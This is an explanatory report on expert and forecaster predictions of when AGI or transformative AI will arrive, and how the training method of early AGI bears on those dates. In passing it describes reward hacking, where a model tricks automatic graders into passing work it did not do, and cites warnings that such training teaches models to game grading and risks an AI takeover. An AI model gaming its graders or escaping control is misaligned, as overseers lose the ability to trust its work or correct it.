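# Expert forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and how knowing the training method of early AGI would change them

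## What the forecasts predict and how frontier AI is trained

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, usually one near or above human ability. Forecasts in 2026 differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In February 2026, users' pooled predictions on the website Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050.

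Much of that spread comes from disagreement over whether the training methods companies use today will be enough. Some of it doesn't reflect real disagreement, because people who give different dates are often predicting different events.

### What counts as arrival

AGI usually means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters have to define "nearly all" and decide which humans to compare the AI against. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition, under which AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Panelists forecast the year by which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. Demis Hassabis's definition is less measurable.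 He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity.

Metaculus uses four conditions, including general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues that they are both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so requiring it could make the forecast date later. But none of the conditions requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might satisfy all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

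Surveys have asked AI researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the definition has changed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's earlier questionnaire, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined it as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) set a much higher bar, that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), at one point pairs the older definition with the newer survey's dates, which makes it look as if respondents were forecasting something considerably easier than they were.

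Forecasters also use one broader milestone and one much narrower one. The broader one is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the idea in 2016, and modellers often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The narrower one is the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It could arrive well before AGI, and forecasters watch it because it would speed up AI research. Their group, the AI Futures Project, reserves "AGI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

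### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with a fixed definition, a forecast date can refer to one of three moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, and economists when it will affect the economy. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

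In the past, the gap between these moments has been long. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. That lag is weak evidence about AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout.

It isn't always clear which moment a forecast refers to. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Their answers were about seventy years later than the answers about every *task*. The RAND review explains the later date by saying that full automation requires deployment, which the question explicitly excluded. Grace and colleagues say some respondents may also have counted deployment, but they don't know what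 accounts for the gap.

### Reading a forecast

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. The full forecast is a probability for every year, and the usual way to compress it is to give three dates. The milestone has a 10% chance of arriving before the 10th percentile date, a 50% chance of arriving before the median and a 90% chance of arriving before the 90th percentile date. These are the August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder from the three members of the AI Futures Project:

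| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates fall within five months of each other, while the late ones span forty years. Halstead's median comes two years after the 10th percentile date and 21 years before the 90th. This lopsided shape is normal for such forecasts because there is a limit to how soon something can happen but hardly any limit to how late. The group has since published another update, so the August figures are already out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes it as one of several updates in November 2026 that moved towards shorter timelines.

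Most forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The HLMI dates apply only if science continues without major disruption.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 shows how much a condition can matter. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI, as the institute defines it, arrives before 2100. The 2050 date applies only if it does. So the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same experts give a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which makes 60% overall. The year with even odds, all things considered, falls between the two, at around 2057 if the probability rises steadily. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

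A forecast can be conditional on a training method in the same way. Someone might expect AGI in 2030 if today's method suffices and in 2050 if it doesn't. That person's overall forecast combines the two cases, weighted by how likely each is.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The leading companies publish little about exactly how they train these models, but the general method is well known.

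The model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. After training on roughly an internet's worth of text, the network holds an enormous amount of knowledge and can imitate almost any author, as the near-future scenario *AI 2027* describes (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

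Pretraining uses text and compute, the number of calculations that go into training. The compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032, though companies also train on text that other models produce.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is different from answering a question, so developers train it further, first on examples of good replies to instructions and then on human preferences. People compare two replies and pick the better one, and a second network learns to score replies so that its scores reproduce those choices. In the standard version, if reply A scores *s* points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a lead of one point means about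 73%. Further training then pushes the main model towards replies with high scores. This stage needs human judgements, but it uses far less data and compute than pretraining. AI models now do some of the grading, using a document in which the company sets out how the model should behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the company can't look inside the network to check that the training worked, so it has to guess from the model's behaviour.

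Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces human judgment with automatic grading. The model makes many attempts at a problem that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or doing a calculation with a known answer, and an algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This requires tasks with automatic graders, as well as compute, which is mostly used to generate the attempts. Longer tasks are harder to write and use more compute per attempt. The grader also rewards any attempt that passes, even if the model used a trick to satisfy the tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking.

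Whether a computer can check the results of a task may strongly affect how good models become at it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time on certain software tasks that would take a skilled person years or even decades. The prediction covers only software that is easy and cheap to verify and needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the post expects models to handle tasks that would take hours or days. Neither figure applies to cognitive work in general.

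Some of a model's ability appears only when people use it. Current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, trying approaches and correcting mistakes, and reinforcement learning has trained them to favour reasoning that leads to right answers. This reasoning uses compute on every question, whereas pretraining uses it once. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it tools, stored notes and other copies of itself to work with. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute at the time of use, and scaffolding) and finds that all four have kept working so far.

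Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, however many people use it. The model can read notes or earlier messages, but it does not absorb them the way an employee absorbs the first month on a job. Companies often release several updated versions a year and may train them on data collected from earlier ones, but that learning happens in a new training run, on the company's schedule.

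### Three routes to early AGI

The first AGI might come from scaling the current method, with larger pretraining runs, more graded tasks and longer reasoning. Its date would depend on how fast companies can add compute, data and tasks. No discovery has to come first, so people who think this method is sufficient tend to give early dates. In their review, Sarma and colleagues put those dates in the late 2020s to early 2030s. This range and the ones that follow are the review's summary of what each camp believes, not the output of a model. The alignment problem, making the system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, would be a larger version of today's. Researchers can already study close relatives of such a system, and they know one fault to look for, a model learning to satisfy its graders. But they would have little time, and the graders would have to assess work that no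 person can easily judge.

The extended current method keeps today's stages and adds a missing ability, usually continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release. The arrival date then depends on how long it takes to find the missing piece and build it into a large model. The RAND review gives the mid-2030s to the 2040s for people who expect to need such targeted innovations. But Hassabis names continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved and still says 2028 or 2029, evidently because he thinks the missing pieces are close. *AI 2027* describes a similar system, whose weights change every day as it trains on data from the previous day's version. If a model kept changing like this, a safety test before release would cover a version that no longer exists a week later, and copies doing different jobs might become different from one another. Alignment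 methods would have to keep working as the system learned.

A new method would be a different kind of learning system. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that models built on next-word prediction lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. He proposes a system that learns abstract representations by observing. Sarma and colleagues classify this as a targeted innovation, but it fits better here because it would replace the pretraining objective. The line between extending the current method and replacing it is unclear in other cases too. The review's estimate for people who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits is the 2050s or later, because researchers would have to invent the new method before scaling it. Alignment researchers would gain years, but they couldn't experiment on the system until it existed. It might not reason in readable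 English or start from a large body of human writing, and techniques that rely on either could fail.

Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind says that current models are weak at continual learning, modelling the world, decision-making and inventing new concepts, and that researchers disagree about whether developing existing designs further can fix these weaknesses, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian-language report on his essay.

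The three dates also depend on one another. If scaled versions of today's models become good enough to do AI research, they might soon find the missing ability or the new method, which would bring the later dates forward by years. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the sceptical view, in which current systems may be unable both to reach AGI and to invent whatever would reach it. People would then have to make the breakthrough themselves, and faster coding would not bring the date forward by much.

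## Surveys and expert panels

Most surveys ask for a date and let respondents make their own assumptions about how companies will train the first AGI. A survey median therefore mixes the three routes in unknown proportions. A few surveys have asked about the training method directly, and the answers match the dates less closely than one might expect.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, starting in 2016. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of these, 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. Separately, 774 people answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply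 than people.

AI Impacts has now published a further round, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, the researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026. These are the years by which the combined answers give each milestone a 50% chance:

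| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples. If these staff expect AGI as early as their employers do, the median is later than the whole field's would be. The 2042 estimate is also two years old, so it reflects none of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

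The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released. Respondents in both rounds also estimated when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment processing site. Those dates came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some difference is natural, because near-term tasks have less room to move than a milestone decades away. But a gap this large suggests that part of the 13-year shift came from a change in how plausible human-level AI seemed after ChatGPT.

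The published medians are calculated from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%) to each person's three points, average all the curves, and find the year when the average crosses 50%. The averaging matters a lot at the early end. The 2023 results put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027, but this need not be a common view, because the average would also be 10% if one respondent in ten were certain of it and the other nine ruled it out. The curves can only represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive by giving that person a very late date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

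### How wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues asked every timing question in two forms, assigned at random. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away, in 2040, among people who named years and 34 years away, in 2057, among people who gave probabilities. The headline figure of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

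Changing the form of the question moved the median by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The question's form can't explain that shift, because both rounds used both forms. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was less than 37 years away, which was the combined answer in 2022.

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Besides any confusion over deployment, differences in how the two questions were introduced may help explain the gap. Before estimating when machines could do all labour, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest case may have led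 them to give later dates for all labour. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which would also make its dates earlier.

The same survey also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate forwards, without allowing for acceleration, gives a third estimate, with a median of 19 more years, or 2042. This is close to the direct HLMI answer and far from 2116. It seems reasonable to give the dates in the 2040s more weight as a statement of what these researchers believed in 2023, but agreement between two questions put to the same population does not show that the population is right.

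### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events). In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does.

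The definition is the demanding one already described, and the median expert put the first probability at 80%. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers every figure in the second step, not only the one for 2050:

| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of arrival this century is 80%, so the 90th percentile date falls after 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047 conditional on arrival this century, which implies a 40% chance by that year.

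The event being forecast is agreement among panelists, and the system must be for sale at a capped price. Both conditions make the date later than when a company first has such a system internally. This may partly explain why the panel's date is later than the AI Impacts date, even though HLMI also covers physical work and should be harder to reach. The two groups also include different kinds of people.

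Wave 8 repeated a question, first asked in the summer of 2025, about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10.

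Levels 9 and 10 total 35%, and a technology on a par with agriculture is roughly what people mean by transformative AI. So the panel's experts gave about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, and the second comes from medians. Still, the difference suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, or without ever meeting it.

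The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters the impact question both times. Their average answer rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters moved from mostly expecting a "technology of the decade" to mostly expecting a "technology of the century".

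Another question from the first wave caused a dispute. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and critics objected that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid should answer 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance of winning the vote.

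The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed to a full analysis of the error by a critic who writes as titotal. One of the institute's report authors defended the question itself, saying that scoring people against the panel's later judgement can reward accuracy where no objective test exists. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take around eight hours. Panelists who expected less had no lower option.

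The error doesn't affect the AGI dates, because for those the panelists gave a real probability that a majority will agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's two later waves dealt with other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers major risks, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

### What researchers say about the training method

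In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers on whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About three quarters doubted it. The question was only about whether scaling would be enough, though people often cite the result as evidence for long timelines. A researcher who thinks AGI also requires continual learning, and that companies will add it by 2029, would count as a doubter.

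In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Under this fairly loose definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough and 19.4% said they are enough.

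Two thirds of the respondents expected AGI within five years or thought it had already arrived, and more than half thought it needs a breakthrough. At least 19 of the 103 people therefore combined an early date with serious doubts about the current method. They may think that a breakthrough is close, or that AI will help to find it. Of all respondents, 26.2% said AI can already accelerate its own development, and another 21.4% expected that within two years.

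With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and people who answer a news site's poll about AI risk may not be typical. Even so, the minimum overlap is hard to attribute to chance. Because the samples and questions differ, comparing the 52.4% with the AAAI figure doesn't show that researchers have grown more confident in today's method.

LEAP's Wave 8 also covered the factors that would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute left the answers out of its summary. The most helpful survey would ask each person for two dates, one if current methods are enough and one if they aren't, and for the probability of each case. None of the published results described here includes these estimates.

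### Company leaders, named researchers and Metaculus

Company leaders give the earliest dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects several from the beginning of the year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AGI within a few years and possibly by 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI said in February that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 at the latest. Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026, if his company xAI could build its infrastructure fast enough, having earlier predicted 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was a decade away because current agents are not close to general ability. (TechBullion misreports the AI Impacts median from 2023 as 2040, so the details deserve some caution.)

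The obvious reason to discount the leaders' forecasts is that their companies raise money on the expectation that AGI is near. But the leaders also see unreleased models and internal results that academics don't, and at least one insider thinks the incentives push the other way. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in 2026, said executives moderate their language in the press and express more fear in private. Coxon was describing fear of what AI might do, but that fear would be odd in executives who didn't expect the technology until 2060.

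Some of the best-known recent statements from researchers are about danger and give a date only indirectly. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, Christiano told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*).

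Christiano's probability that an AI capable of a takeover exists by late 2029 must be at least as high as his probability of a takeover by then. He gave no figure, and such an AI might not meet anyone's definition of AGI. It could be poor at surgery, for instance, or never go on sale. His concern is that current training, which rewards models for high scores, teaches them to game the grading. This problem would matter less if early AGI came from a different training method.

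Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", which sets a similar but weaker bound, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has said that AI "might be just in a few years". Worried people have a reason to speak up and reporters have a reason to quote them, so these statements can't show how common the view is.

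By early 2026, the pooled forecast of nearly 2,000 Metaculus contributors gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020, the site's median forecast was about fifty years away. Contributors choose to take part, which probably favours people who already think AI is important, and the site's definition of AGI is lenient in some respects. Even so, the gap with LEAP's experts is large, since the Metaculus forecast reaches 25% ten years before theirs reaches 20%.

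### How well these groups have forecast

No one can score an AGI forecast yet, but many of the people who make them have also made forecasts that can now be checked. AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 forecasters came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters reported some experience in AI, generally five years or less. The group had very short timelines, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

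| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

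The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well on the whole, though they greatly underestimated the Cybench score and modestly overestimated the one for SWE-bench Verified. Their other forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

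Forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, so the results give little support to short timelines. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it and the other doesn't. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is several decades away. RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike a research project with millions of lines of code.

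LEAP's panelists have done worse on benchmarks, nearly always by expecting too little progress. Wave 8 asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The research organisation METR measures this as the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

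The same experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above Mythos's horizon, so even at one doubling a year, models would reach it in the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters said 2028, which looks like a better forecast, and the public said 2037.

Experts similarly underestimated progress in the November and December 2025 wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast for AI's score on a set of hard programming problems as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This example is weaker than the time-horizon one because the test has only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. However, the institute had already found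 that experts and superforecasters were too cautious on three older benchmarks.

The largest known error concerns mathematics. Todd points out that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the proof is computer-checked. LEAP's experts were closer but still far off, giving a 60% chance in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. One reason he gives is that he expected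 a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

How relevant this error is to AGI depends on the training method. Mathematics is nearly ideal for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks because a computer can check a formal proof. A 28-year error there is strong evidence that researchers underestimated the current method where it works best. It is weaker evidence about running a company or a laboratory, where success is slow to appear and hard to grade.

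Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that things leaders promised in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Suleyman predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months. If that also took one to three times as long as promised, it would arrive between February 2027 and August 2030, though a pattern based on short-range promises may not hold for longer ones.

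AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record for prominent forecasters. By September 2026, one of the site's five settled predictions had come true: an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. The two verdicts are compatible because the site picks the highest-profile predictions and marks each one as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so something that arrives six months late counts the same as something that never arrives.

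Most of these errors come from one period, when progress sped up and nearly all forecasters underestimated it, so there were fewer independent failures than missed benchmarks. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

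## Forecasts built from computing power

Forecasters can also calculate a date from trends instead of asking people for one. They usually estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and how fast the compute available to AI companies is growing, then work out how many years will pass before someone has enough for the training run. The training method affects the forecast because some methods need far more compute than others.

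The best-known calculation is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra shared a draft that September and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### How much compute is enough

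Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a single "transformative model", one whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast is conditional on one of several possible routes to transformative AI, which is training one very large model with something like the techniques of 2020. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives several reasons for focusing on compute. Many ideas behind deep learning are decades old and worked well only once researchers had more compute. Larger training runs also improve models by fairly predictable amounts, and compute is easier to measure than data or ideas. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

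Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would take, but Cotra reasoned that whatever amount of computation produced the human brain must be enough. "Produced" can mean several things. If it means what a brain does between birth and the age of 32, the figure is around 10^27 FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10^28 and gave it little weight, partly because human-made things are rarely as efficient as their natural equivalents, and partly because so low a figure would have made AI systems that already existed in 2020 likely to be transformative. If it means the whole evolution of the brain, the count has to include every animal since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, and arrived at 10^41 FLOP.

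The other estimates start from the brain's computing speed. Suppose a model does as much calculation as a brain for each second's worth of experience, which for a language model is the three or four words a person reads in a second. Its training compute then depends on how much experience it needs, which depends in turn on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model learning to predict the next word, this is clear almost at once, but for a model learning to run research projects by running them, it might take months. If both models need the same number of changes, and one needs a thousand times more data to judge each change, it needs about a thousand times more compute.

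| Anchor | What training would have to involve | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning as efficiently as a growing person | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Lessons of a second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes, and lessons lasting years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
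| Long horizon | Lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Repeating the evolution of the brain | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

These compute estimates are guesses about the training method, although they look like guesses about biology. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, so it fits the short-horizon estimate. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives feedback only after a whole attempt, so an AGI that needed practice on tasks lasting days would fall near the medium-horizon estimate, and one that had to learn from year-long projects would fall near the long-horizon one. A new method could fall almost anywhere in the range. A system that learned as efficiently as a child would need the least compute, while a blind search for a better learning algorithm could need the most. So a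 forecaster who is sure that AGI requires a new method still doesn't know whether it requires more compute.

The anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41, but their average is fairly stable. Weighting the exponents as Cotra did gives about 10^34.8, close to the medium-horizon figure alone. Scott Alexander defends the report on this basis in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the result. Critics reply that the cancellation shows the result doesn't depend on these two implausible anchors, but is no evidence that the result is correct.

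Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, rejected the whole approach because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a change of method too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress. He compared it to the difference between 1900, when no amount of effort would have produced an aeroplane, and 1920. Astral Codex Ten answers that no such change has come. It argues that larger training runs have kept improving models predictably, and that the main surprise since 2020, long reasoning at the time of use, was too small to overturn a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders do count long reasoning as such a change. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the improvement must have come from elsewhere.

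Yudkowsky's other argument, which has held up better, was that if the current method couldn't produce transformative AI until the 2050s, people would look hard for another method and probably find it sooner. The date forecast for one method is therefore a kind of upper limit on the date forecast for all methods together. Cotra accepted a version of this, and thought the calculation understated the chance of transformative AI in later decades because researchers would have found other methods by then. She also thought it overstated the chance in the near term because it left out regulation and other unforeseen obstacles.

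### From compute to dates

To convert compute requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends. After a rapid increase up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed by anchor. The combined forecast gave transformative AI an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that these dates were close to her overall view at the time.

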